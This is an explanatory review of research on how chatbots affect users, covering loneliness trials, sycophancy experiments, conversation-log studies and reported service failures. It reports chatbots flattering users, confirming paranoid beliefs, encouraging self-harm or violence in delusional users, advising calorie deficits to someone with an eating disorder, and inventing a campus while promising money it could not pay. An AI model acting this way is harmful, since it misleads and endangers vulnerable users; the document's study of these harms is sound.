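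### Measuring loneliness, dependence and contact

People who see others often can still feel lonely, so researchers measure loneliness separately from social contact. Fang and colleagues used a short version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale, in which people rate how often each of eight statements applies to them. The ratings are averaged to give a score from 1 to 4. Participants' mean score at the start was 2.22, with a standard deviation of 0.77. A second questionnaire, scored from 0 to 5, measured their contact with family and friends.

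Fang and colleagues measured emotional dependence by asking participants how much they needed the chatbot and how distressed they felt without it. A separate scale for problematic use covered compulsive use that harms the rest of a person's life. After the first week, the average scores were 1.45 for dependence and 1.20 for problematic use, both close to the minimum of 1. When nearly everyone reports almost no dependence, a few people can get much worse without changing the average much.

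People also misjudge their own habits. Two weeks after the deactivation experiment, participants who had gone without AI for a fortnight reported using it much less than the comparison group did. But ChatGPT records shared by 326 participants showed no detectable difference between the groups. To rely less on memory, Zhao and colleagues also sent participants short daily surveys asking how many people they had dealt with and how long they had spent socialising.

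*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) also tested behaviour. At the end of a four-week trial, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot, and 44% did. Those who said goodbye had reported more sadness when conversations ended (65.6 on a 100-point scale) than those who left without a goodbye (35.9). This measure is hard to interpret on its own, because people who had talked to the coldest version of the chatbot also said goodbye at a high rate, and some of them may just have been polite.

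### Two weeks without ChatGPT

Zhao and colleagues recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. About 84% used it most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to stop using AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to stop for one day. They gave the comparison group a one-day break instead of none so that both groups would have a similar idea of what the study was about and fewer people would drop out. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT histories for messages sent from any device.

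The table gives the difference between the groups in how much each outcome changed. The third column expresses that difference as the percentile where a person who started at the 50th percentile would end up, assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

| Outcome | Difference in standard deviations | New position of the middle person | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | 46th percentile | Yes |
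| Social support | +0.10 | 54th percentile | Yes |
| In-person contact | +0.18 | 57th percentile | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 | 55th percentile | No |
| Daily working time | −0.05 | 48th percentile | No |
| Loneliness two weeks later | −0.16 | 43rd percentile | Yes |

These are small changes. On the eight-question scale in the OpenAI and MIT trial, a drop of 0.10 standard deviations would be about 0.08 points, the same as if six people in ten gave a slightly less lonely answer to one question and all other answers stayed the same. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.19 standard deviations. The larger figure at the follow-up has an even wider interval, so it doesn't show that the effect grew after people went back to ChatGPT.

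Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on participants' mood or general well-being. They report in their abstract that deactivation increased the time people spent socialising. The average difference over the fortnight was not statistically significant, but the gap between the groups widened significantly from day to day.

In written comments, 41.5% of the two-week group described better social interactions, 42.3% little or no change, and 8.8% worse or mixed ones. Only 7.7% mentioned turning to people instead of a chatbot, for example by asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. Slightly more, 9.2%, mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions because they spent less time on their devices. If spending less time on devices was the main reason for the improvement, giving up some other use of a screen might have worked just as well.

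In the two-week group, 85.9% of participants completed the final survey, compared with 74.3% in the one-day group. If the people who left the one-day group were mostly the less lonely ones, the group would look lonelier than it was. Zhao and colleagues reweighted the results to account for dropout and got similar estimates, but reweighting corrects only for differences they measured.

Money may explain the uneven dropout, since people who stayed off AI for two weeks earned an $80 bonus and the others earned $5.71. The bonus, or the satisfaction of keeping a difficult promise, might also have affected their answers. Participants necessarily knew which group they were in, and those who gave up ChatGPT for two weeks may have looked for signs that it did them good. However, nearly a fifth of those who finished in the two-week group had broken the rules at least once, which would tend to make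 the measured effect smaller.

The researchers designed the experiment to detect effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations, three times the effect they found on loneliness. When an experiment only just detects a small effect, its estimate is more likely to be too high than too low. The researchers also changed their main statistical model after registering their plan, but the original kind of analysis gave similar results. A second experiment of this kind, with several thousand people, would be more useful than any further analysis of the first.

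### Warm, cold and flattering chatbots

In the OpenAI and MIT trial, participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and reported more dependence. But they chose to use it more, so the cause is unclear. Heavy use may make people lonely, lonely people may talk to ChatGPT more, or something else, such as losing a job, may lead to both.

The comparisons between voice and text in Fang and colleagues' trial are less secure than random assignment would usually make them. After adjusting for time spent, the researchers found that people who used voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. But voice also led people to talk for longer, an average of 5.6 to 6.2 minutes a day instead of 4.4. The adjusted comparison therefore matches people who typed for six minutes, which was a lot for that group, with people who spoke for six minutes,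 which was ordinary. These two groups may differ in other ways, so the adjustment gives up part of the protection that random assignment provides.

Kirk and colleagues altered the internal calculations of Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, to make it warmer or colder by measured amounts, so that it did more or less to build a relationship with the user. The 2,028 British participants each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. People rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth, so a one-day test would have overestimated the lasting appeal of warmth nearly threefold.

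Attachment did not fade in the same way. People who used warm versions reported more sadness when conversations ended, by an average of 6 points over the month, and the gap widened slightly from week to week. Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of all participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which they regard as a sign of dependency. That percentage is weak evidence by itself, because about a quarter of participants would show this pattern if their ratings drifted up or down at random. The comparison between versions is better evidence, and it suggests one extra case for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one.

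Warm and cold versions had practically the same effect on depression, anxiety and general well-being (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations, interval −0.05 to 0.05). Their effects on loneliness and social connection did not differ detectably. This is consistent with the deactivation experiment, because everyone in these comparisons had a chatbot. If people become lonelier because they ask a chatbot things they would have asked a friend, a cold chatbot could have that effect as easily as a warm one.

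*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial of sycophancy, the flattering agreement that led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update. The 1,364 American participants either discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or were given no chatbot. Those with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one, but spent no less time with others. They felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by other people, which may have made the people around them seem less understanding by comparison.

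The two experiments point to different effects. Giving up AI increased contact with people, whereas flattery made existing contact a little less satisfying but did not reduce its amount. A trial that measured only hours spent with friends would have missed the second effect.

### One conversation about a quarrel

Stanford researchers led by Myra Cheng studied judgement more directly in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026). They first compared 11 models with people and found, in their best-known result, that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans".

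This figure appears to be a difference in percentage points, and a relative increase would mean something quite different. It combines results from three sets of material:

- On 3,027 requests for personal advice, human advisers endorsed what the person had done or planned to do 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher. The chart labels show the difference from 39%, which puts the models at about 87%. A relative increase of 48% would put them at only 58%.
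- On 2,000 Reddit posts, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time and people 0%. The human figure is zero because the researchers chose posts whose writers the Reddit community had judged to be in the wrong. No percentage increase over zero exists.
- On 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time. This is a plain rate without a human comparison.

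The average of 48, 51 and 47 is 48.7, or 49 when rounded. For the advice requests and the harmful statements, the rates also exclude replies that did not clearly endorse or reject the action. The typical model gave 885 clear replies to the 3,027 requests for advice, so the 87% is based on fewer than a third of its answers.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants recalled a real conflict, such as having excluded someone, and discussed it with a GPT-4o chatbot over eight rounds of messages. The researchers instructed the chatbot to treat the actions of half the participants as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and those of the other half as the opposite.

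Afterwards, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves as more in the right, by 1.04 points on a seven-point scale. Their willingness to repair the relationship was 0.49 points lower, or about 10%. This score averaged their ratings of three statements about whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people imagined themselves in somebody else's conflict and read a single reply. In letters to the other person, 50% of those who had read a sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

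Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more. In the live conversations, their questionnaire scores were 8% higher for trust in its competence and 9% higher for trust in its honesty and good will. They were also 13% more willing to use it again. Better advice doesn't explain these differences, since the chatbot's instructions fixed its verdict before the conversation began. In one of the experiments with imagined conflicts, the researchers told some readers that a person had written the reply. These readers trusted it more than those who believed an AI had written it, but sycophancy affected both groups' judgement by about the same amount.

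The experiments compare a chatbot that takes the user's side with one that condemns the user, so they can't show how much of the difference came from flattery making people surer of themselves and how much from criticism making them more willing to apologise. The researchers considered a neutral version but found that people often read neutral replies as approval. They also didn't check whether anyone apologised in real life. However, *Tailored to you* (2026) reports that a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues found that people said they had followed an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. Intentions formed in a chat may therefore well lead to action.

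### Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot

The *Science* experiments suggest that a flattering chatbot would push people further in the direction they already lean. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested this on 30 decisions that economists often study, such as how to share $3 with a stranger, how much to invest in a fund and how much tax somebody owes. About 1,500 participants each made ten of these decisions. They stated which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or first talked for a few minutes to an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one.

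The ordinary chatbot was also sycophantic, with 62% of its arguments supporting the participant's leaning. Even so, talking to it brought the decisions of people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. The average gap was 1.03 standard deviations without a chat, and the chat narrowed it by 0.22, or about a fifth. If people who leaned towards generosity would have given the stranger $1.80 and the others 60 cents, a change of that size would cut the gap from $1.20 to about 95 cents.

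After the chat, people's errors on questions with a correct answer shrank by 0.12 standard deviations. This is evidence against the possibility that the gap narrowed because the chat distracted some people so much that they chose at random, which should have increased their errors. In the three yes-or-no tasks, part of the narrowing may be an artefact of having only two options. When the researchers used people's stated certainty in those tasks instead of their choices, the overall estimate fell to 0.13, which is still clearly different from zero.

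Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82.3% of whom wrongly predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart. Even the more sycophantic version, 77% of whose arguments supported the participant's leaning, left the gap about as wide as it was without a chat.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect flattery and discount it. If a friend praises every plan you mention, you learn to notice how warm the praise is and any doubts she mentions. In the same way, a chatbot's facts and its few opposing arguments could still change someone's mind. In support of this, people who used AI at least weekly changed their views more than people who used it less often. But frequent users may simply give more weight to what a chatbot writes, which would produce the same pattern.

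### Why the two results seem to clash

The type of decision may explain the conflicting results, but moral content alone doesn't. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and other tasks, or between tasks with and without a correct answer. Their moral tasks involved things like money for a stranger or a carbon offset. Participants didn't have to judge their own behavior in a personal conflict, such as whether they had treated a sister badly. In those conflicts, people have a much stronger wish to be in the right, and the chatbot gets only one side of the story. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery may do more harm in such cases.

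The studies also measured different outcomes. One recorded decisions, most of them with small sums at stake, and the other recorded how right people felt and what they intended to do. In the 30 tasks, participants who had talked to the ordinary chatbot were more confident that they had chosen well, even though on average they had moved away from their starting positions. Measuring only confidence would have made it look as if the chatbot had entrenched their views.

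The comparison condition seems to explain the most. The table sets out what each comparison found.

| Comparison | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic or condemning chatbot (*Science* paper) | The user's own conflict | Users felt more in the right and less willing to make amends |
| Sycophantic or neutral chatbot (Ibrahim and colleagues) | Conflicts | No detectable change in blame or in taking the other person's view |
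| More sycophantic or ordinary chatbot (Conlon and Schwardmann) | 30 decisions | Opposite sides 0.18 standard deviations further apart |
| More sycophantic chatbot or no chat (Conlon and Schwardmann) | 30 decisions | No detectable change |
| Ordinary chatbot or no chat (Conlon and Schwardmann) | 30 decisions | Opposite sides 0.22 standard deviations closer together |

When Conlon and Schwardmann compare more flattery with less, as the *Science* paper does, their result is in the same direction. They find the convergence only when they compare a chatbot with no chatbot. The second row comes from an additional experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which 1,099 people took part. It concerned conflicts, like the *Science* experiments, but used a neutral chatbot for comparison and found no detectable harm to how people saw the other person. This is the best evidence that condemnation, as well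 as flattery, produced the large effects in the *Science* paper. It isn't conclusive, because blaming somebody else is not the same as refusing to apologise, and people may have taken the neutral replies as approval.

The comparison a reader needs depends on the decision she faces. A developer choosing how a chatbot should respond to a quarrel can use the *Science* result, which shows that the choice affects users. Someone deciding whether to ask ChatGPT about the quarrel at all needs to know what would happen if she didn't. To find out, researchers could repeat the live-conversation experiment and add a third group that spends the same time writing about the conflict alone. A month later, they could ask all participants whether they had apologised.

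The results also differ on whether people prefer sycophantic chatbots. In a separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 54.6% of 500 people who had tried all three chatbots chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, but by less than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. These results are compatible if people like about as much agreement as ordinary chatbots already give. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 102 other models and found that all of them favoured the user's leaning, with no upward trend since 2024.

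### Years, and people outside the trial

None of these trials lasted longer than four weeks. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), itself a three-week trial, notes that earlier trials ran for three to five weeks. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a six-week trial of a purpose-built well-being chatbot for US students. Effects measured over a few weeks can't simply be multiplied to estimate the effect over a year. If giving up ChatGPT kept reducing loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations every two weeks, a person of average loneliness would be less lonely than 99% of people after a year. The effect must level off at some point, or it may reverse once asking friends for help instead is no longer novel.

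Zhao and colleagues found that people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from stopping, which would fit a harm that builds up over years. But sign-up dates were not randomly assigned, and people who joined in the first months may differ from later users in age, work or temperament.

Longer studies usually lack random assignment and lose many of their participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters. Only 439 responded to a second survey about a year later. Sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted less interaction with people and, through that, lower well-being. The analysis corrected for dropout, but it couldn't rule out that people whose lives were getting worse turned to the chatbot for company.

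Companies could run longer trials more easily than universities could. When a company introduces a memory feature or a warmer voice, it can withhold the feature from a random 1% of users for a year and survey both groups. The chatbot will change in other ways several times that year, so the trial would measure the feature's effect amid those changes, which is also how users experience it.

A longer trial would still not measure effects on people outside it. One participant in the deactivation experiment phoned her mother for a recipe, but no survey recorded whether the call made her mother less lonely. If a chatbot persuades someone not to apologise, the other person in the quarrel is also worse off. Effects may also differ when everyone changes their behaviour together. One person who gives up ChatGPT can ask colleagues for help because they have time to answer. If the whole office gave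 it up, colleagues might all be too busy, or they might get back into the habit of helping one another.

To measure this, researchers would have to assign whole schools, offices or towns to different conditions and survey everyone in them. Such trials need many more people than trials that assign individuals, because members of a group resemble one another. If each group has *m* people and the correlation between members of the same group is ρ, the effective sample size is the number of people divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. For example, with 40 schools of 100 pupils each and a correlation of 0.02, the 4,000 pupils would provide about as much information as 1,340 people assigned individually.

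Rare and severe harms are hard to study in trials. The *Science* study used fairly minor conflicts to avoid distressing people, and no ethics board would let anyone assign a suicidal person to a flattering chatbot. By the rule of three, even a trial in which none of 1,000 people came to serious harm would rule out only rates above about 0.3%. To study rarer harms, researchers have to look at records of ordinary conversations between people and chatbots.

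## Real conversations and reported failures after release

Records of ordinary conversations cover far more people than any trial, and the people in them had their own reasons for talking to the chatbot. But the records usually have no control group, and most don't show what the user did next.

Companies have their own chatbots' conversations and can label them with a classifier, a program (now usually an LLM) that gives each conversation a label such as "mentions suicide". Outside researchers can use public collections such as WildChat, which contains ChatGPT conversations from people who opted in to their release, and ShareChat, which contains conversations that users had shared publicly. They can also ask users to download and donate their chat histories.

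None of these sources represents all chatbot use. A company sees only its own users and chooses which results to publish. People may avoid embarrassing topics when they know strangers may read the conversation. Someone whose chatbot use went badly may have more reason to donate their chat history than someone who used a chatbot for recipes.

*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimates how many users show signs of distress. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines conversations in which Anthropic's chatbot Claude might distort a user's beliefs or decisions. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) measures sycophancy in advice. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) uses the public collections to study how people question chatbots' answers. Cheng and colleagues combined public and donated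 chats. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyses the chats of people who reported psychological harm.

| Source | Whose conversations | What labelled them | How people checked the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT's weekly users in 2025 | OpenAI's own systems | No error rates given with the estimates |
| Sharma and colleagues | 1.5 million Claude chats from one week in December 2025 | Claude Haiku 4.5, then Claude Opus 4.5 | Over 95% of labels within one level of a person's, on a four-level scale |
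| Anthropic | About 639,000 Claude users, March and April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Staff read a small subset, with users' permission |
| Biswas and Lin | 98,007 chats from ShareChat and WildChat | Qwen3-30B-A3B | One person agreed with 89% of "checking" labels and 92% of "challenging" ones |
| Cheng and colleagues | About 68,000 public prompts and 140,834 from 52 donors | Gemini 2.5 Pro | κ of at least 0.67 with each of two people |
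| Moore and colleagues | 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people | Gemini 3 Flash | κ of 0.57 with the majority of three people |

### Looking for something rare

When a classifier looks for something rare, most of its flags can be wrong even if it seldom makes a mistake. Suppose 1,500 of a million conversations contain a crisis, such as a user planning suicide, and the classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 1,350 conversations correctly and 9,985 wrongly, so about 88% of its flags would be wrong.

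| | Conversations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| With a crisis | 1,500 | 1,350 |
| Without a crisis | 998,500 | 9,985 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 11,335 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flags, or about 12%, are correct. If the company sent a crisis message to everyone whose conversation it flagged, about seven people who didn't need the message would get it for each person who did.

Anyone who simply counted the flags would also conclude that 1.13% of conversations contain a crisis, over seven times the true share. A researcher who knows both error rates can correct for this:

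true share = (flagged share − false-flag rate) / (share of crises caught − false-flag rate)

With the numbers above, this gives (1.1335% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 0.15%. But the correction works only if she knows the false-flag rate very precisely. If she used 0.9% for that rate, she would get 0.26%, and if she used 1.1%, she would get 0.04%. To measure a rate of about 1% to within 0.1 percentage points, people would have to read roughly 38,000 ordinary conversations.

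A stricter classifier wrongly flags fewer messages but misses more real cases. Moore and colleagues had the model score each message from 0 to 10 and, for suicidal thoughts, counted only scores of 9 or more. Two researchers then read all 81 flagged messages and confirmed 69. If about half the messages came from users, the classifier wrongly flagged about one user message in 16,000. Nobody knows how many suicidal messages it missed, because the researchers couldn't read the rest. For violent thoughts, they confirmed only 82 of 133 flags.

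### Figures from OpenAI and Anthropic

In October 2025, OpenAI published these estimates for ChatGPT.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including implicit signs of suicidal thoughts |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The Decoder calculated that, with 800 million weekly users at the time, these percentages represented about 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other groups. OpenAI warns that because such conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the figures substantially. The 0.15% is a share of users, who may each have many conversations a week. The share of conversations with signs of suicidal intent is therefore probably even smaller, and a classifier would need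 an even lower false-positive rate to find them reliably.

The estimates don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. Some people in any population of that size are suicidal or psychotic, and some of them will talk to a chatbot about it. To find out whether ChatGPT helps them or makes their condition worse, OpenAI would have to compare these users with similar people who didn't use it.

OpenAI also reported that an update to GPT-5 had cut the rate of replies that broke its guidelines in these conversations by 65% to 80%, but it didn't give the starting rate. A 65% cut could mean a fall from 30% of replies to about 10%, or from 3% to about 1%, so readers can't tell how common these replies still are. The clinicians who graded replies for OpenAI agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, so there is no undisputed standard for checking a classifier's accuracy.

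Some warning signs are spread over several conversations, and a classifier that reads one conversation at a time will miss them. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes that ChatGPT can now carry over from an earlier high-risk conversation. In OpenAI's own tests, these updates improved GPT-5.5 Instant's safe-response performance by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases that ran over several conversations. The company did not update its estimates of how common such cases are.

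Sharma and colleagues looked for a wider range of harm, rating how far each conversation might lead a user to believe something false or to let the chatbot make a moral judgement or a value-laden personal decision for them. They found a severe risk of false belief in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of the severe cases, Claude confirmed a user's belief that relatives and intelligence services were stalking them. About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis.

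Risk varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which accounted for about 40% of use. The average is therefore a poor guide to the risk for someone who asks Claude about their marriage, because it includes so many programming conversations.

The researchers also looked for evidence that the harm had happened, such as a user who sent a message Claude had drafted and came back to write "it wasn't me". In 0.048% of conversations they found signs that the user had adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they found signs that the user had acted against their own values. They think these figures are probably lower bounds, because few people return to a conversation to express regret. Cases the classifier missed would make the estimate too low, but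 false flags would make it too high. If Claude Opus wrongly rated just one conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about two thirds of the 0.076%.

The human check doesn't rule this out. The scale had four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe), and the classifier's label counted as close if it was within one level of the person's. A classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be close on all of them except those the person rated severe.

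Anthropic's later analysis found that about 6% of users' conversations asked for personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when the user pushed back, compared with 9% when they did not. One Claude model graded the replies of others, so if the models have the same threshold for excessive reassurance, the grader may have missed replies that a person would call flattery.

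Anthropic used some of these failures to test newer models. It took conversations that users had shared through the feedback button, chose ones where older models had been sycophantic, and had newer models continue them. In relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement came from its new training data, because other things also changed between the two models.

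Feedback buttons are a poor way to identify conversations that deserve attention. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with a moderate or severe risk received more thumbs up than average. Users had similarly liked the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Conversations with these risks also became more common in Claude's feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, though the mix of people who gave feedback may have changed.

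### How people question answers

Biswas and Lin looked at what users wrote right after an answer they could have checked. A user might ask for evidence ("Where did you get that?"), dispute the answer ("The sign on the door says six"), or carry on. Users asked for evidence or disputed the answer in 28.7% of 368,644 such exchanges.

The true share could easily be higher. The one person who checked the labels looked only at replies the classifier had marked as checking or challenging, so nobody measured how many it had missed. If a tenth of the marked replies were wrong and the classifier had missed a quarter of the real ones, the true share would be about 34%.

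The other 71% doesn't measure overreliance either. Many of those answers were probably right, and some users will have checked them elsewhere without telling the chatbot. The collections have no answer key, so researchers can't apply the laboratory measures of reliance to them.

Users in these chats saw little evidence for the answers they received. The researchers' software flagged 31.9% of answers as appealing to research, experts or some other authority, but found a web address in only 1.3%. In a small check, about a third of the flagged appeals to authority were false positives, and some links may have been lost when people exported their chats. Even so, Biswas and Lin estimate that there were 10 to 20 appeals to authority for every written-out link.

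Users questioned answers much more often in some conversations than in others. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such exchanges, users questioned at least 71% of the answers. Conversations that began with a technical problem were nearly three times as likely to be in this group as those about writing. This may be because users find out quickly when a computer fix fails but have no similar test for a weak paragraph.

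### Asking a chatbot to decide

Cheng and colleagues studied personal questions without an agreed answer. They separated requests for a verdict, which they call "oracle" use, from requests for help with thinking. For example, a user who asks "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" wants a verdict, while a user who asks which factors might make the criticism fair or unfair still makes the judgement themselves.

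In two public collections of conversations, WildChat and the smaller ThoughtTrace, more than 90% of personal questions about how to understand or judge something asked for a verdict. When people were deciding what to do, only about 45% asked the chatbot to choose, and the rest asked for options or likely consequences.

The donors were not a random sample of users. Of the 932 people who began the survey, 139 qualified because they regularly used ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters and had more than 50 past conversations, and 52 of those finished. Their records are unusually useful because they cover the same people for up to four years. The odds that a given donor would ask for a verdict when raising a personal question rose by 40% a year. Someone who asked for a verdict in half of their personal questions would do so in about 58% of them a year later.

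That increase depends on the denominator. As a share of all the messages donors sent, requests for a verdict did not rise detectably, partly because donors less often asked the chatbot to write personal messages for them. There was no overall rise in WildChat either. Only 12 of the 52 donors correctly named the role they most often gave the chatbot.

Chat records from a trial can help identify causes. Cheng and colleagues ran their classifier over 95,405 messages from Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial of sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots. People asked for verdicts in 5.4% of messages to the sycophantic chatbot and 5.5% to the challenging one, compared with 4.4% to the neutral one. Flattery alone therefore can't explain the difference. Perhaps people ask for more verdicts from a chatbot that readily gives them, whether or not it takes their side.

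### Chats of people with delusions

Moore and colleagues, a Stanford-led group, recruited people who believed that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. They advertised a survey and received further records through the Human Line Project, a support group for people emotionally harmed by AI. They kept only records with signs of delusion, which left 19 users. About half discussed invented scientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half discussed whether the AI was sentient. One user died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

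More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic under the paper's broad definition, which includes summarising what the user has just said. The chatbots did this in 36.3% of their messages, but good listeners do it too. More alarmingly, in 37.5% of messages the chatbots told users that they or their ideas had great significance. We can't tell how unusual either figure is without chats from similar people who came to no harm.

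When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to help 56.4% of the time. It encouraged or enabled self-harm 9.9% of the time, or after about seven of the 69 messages, and one or two users could account for all of those. After violent thoughts, it encouraged the user in 33.3% of cases and discouraged violence in 16.7%. (One passage of the paper gives 17% for encouragement, apparently by confusing the two figures.)

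Conversations continued more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. Affection may keep people talking, or people who are already deeply involved may both talk longer and become affectionate. The records don't show which explanation is right, but they can be used to build realistic tests. *DelusionEval* (2026) turns the transcripts of 18 users into 677 unfinished conversations and has current chatbots write the next reply. The chatbots still showed behaviours typical of these delusional conversations.

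### Four failures in service

Studies of real conversations examine patterns across many users. Court decisions and news reports describe individual failures in more detail, sometimes including what the user did next.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The reply's words "bereavement fares" linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, bought two flights at full price and then couldn't get the refund.

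In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt, and awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees. It found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot, because customers have no reason to check one part of a company's website against another. Air Canada could have caught the error with a scripted test containing one question for each rule in its fare policy, including a question from someone who had already flown. The tribunal received no information about how the chatbot worked, so the reply may have come from an LLM or from text that an employee had written.

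In 2023, New York City launched a chatbot to explain its rules to business owners. When reporters from The Markup and THE CITY tested it in 2024, it told them that employers could take a cut of workers' tips, landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, and shops could refuse cash. All three are illegal. *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law* (Offenhartz, 2024) reported that the city left it online.

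The city later improved some answers and added warnings not to treat the replies as legal advice. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that a new mayor called the chatbot "functionally unusable", and the city took it down by 4 February 2026. The coverage names no business that acted on the wrong advice, so the harm to users is unknown. City lawyers could have used the reporters' method before launch, writing a question for each important rule and marking the answers in a few days.

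The US National Eating Disorders Association took the chatbot Tessa offline in 2023, within days of a complaint by Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had had an eating disorder. She reported that Tessa had advised her to lose weight, count calories and aim for a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. Such advice can make an eating disorder worse. Maxwell recognised the danger and did not follow the advice, and no public report identifies anyone who did.

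Tessa had been tested more rigorously than most chatbots. In a randomised trial with about 700 women, an earlier version with prewritten replies reduced their worries about weight and shape. The company running the chatbot then added generative AI, and the researchers who had developed the original program said they hadn't known about the change. The trial was therefore good evidence only about the earlier version. Asking the chatbot the same set of safety questions after every change by the supplier would probably have revealed the new replies, if at least one question came from a user who mentioned an eating disorder and asked how to lose weight.

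In June 2025, a Chinese user named Liang asked a chatbot about a university for a sibling's college application. According to Sixth Tone, the chatbot invented a campus and kept repeating the claim when Liang disputed it. *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (Li, 2026) describes the error as the wrong location for a main campus. The chatbot offered 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and when Liang presented evidence, it suggested that he sue for damages at the Hangzhou Internet Court.

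Liang did so and asked for nearly 10,000 yuan. The court dismissed the claim in January 2026, ruling that a chatbot cannot make a binding promise on its developer's behalf without authorisation. Neither side appealed. Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations* adds that users must prove both fault by the developer and concrete harm, which Liang had not shown. Moffatt could show both the airline's carelessness and the extra cost of two tickets.

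A single question about the university might have revealed the false campus. A tester could have found the promise of money only by disputing the answer over several messages, as Liang did, and checking whether the chatbot corrected itself or offered something it couldn't deliver.

### From one failure to a failure rate

Each of these cases is enough to refute a company's claim that the failure can't happen, but none shows how often it does. Air Canada's chatbot may have given the same wrong rule to every customer who asked Moffatt's question if the reply was fixed text, but perhaps to only one in a thousand if an LLM wrote it. The tribunal didn't need to find out which, because it could decide the case on Moffatt's loss alone.

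Reported failures are also a biased sample. An error becomes a reported failure only if a user notices it, keeps proof and cares enough to complain, and a journalist or a court then takes an interest. Moffatt, for example, had a screenshot and had lost several hundred dollars.

Conversations quoted in lawsuits are also a selected sample. OpenAI reports that a court has brought together a number of mental-health cases about ChatGPT in one California proceeding. *"YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!" Affirmative Narration as Interactional Strategy* (2026), which analyses conversations from such lawsuits, warns that the lawyers chose excerpts that support their case. The excerpts can prove that ChatGPT wrote certain sentences, but they don't show how it replied in the rest of the conversation.

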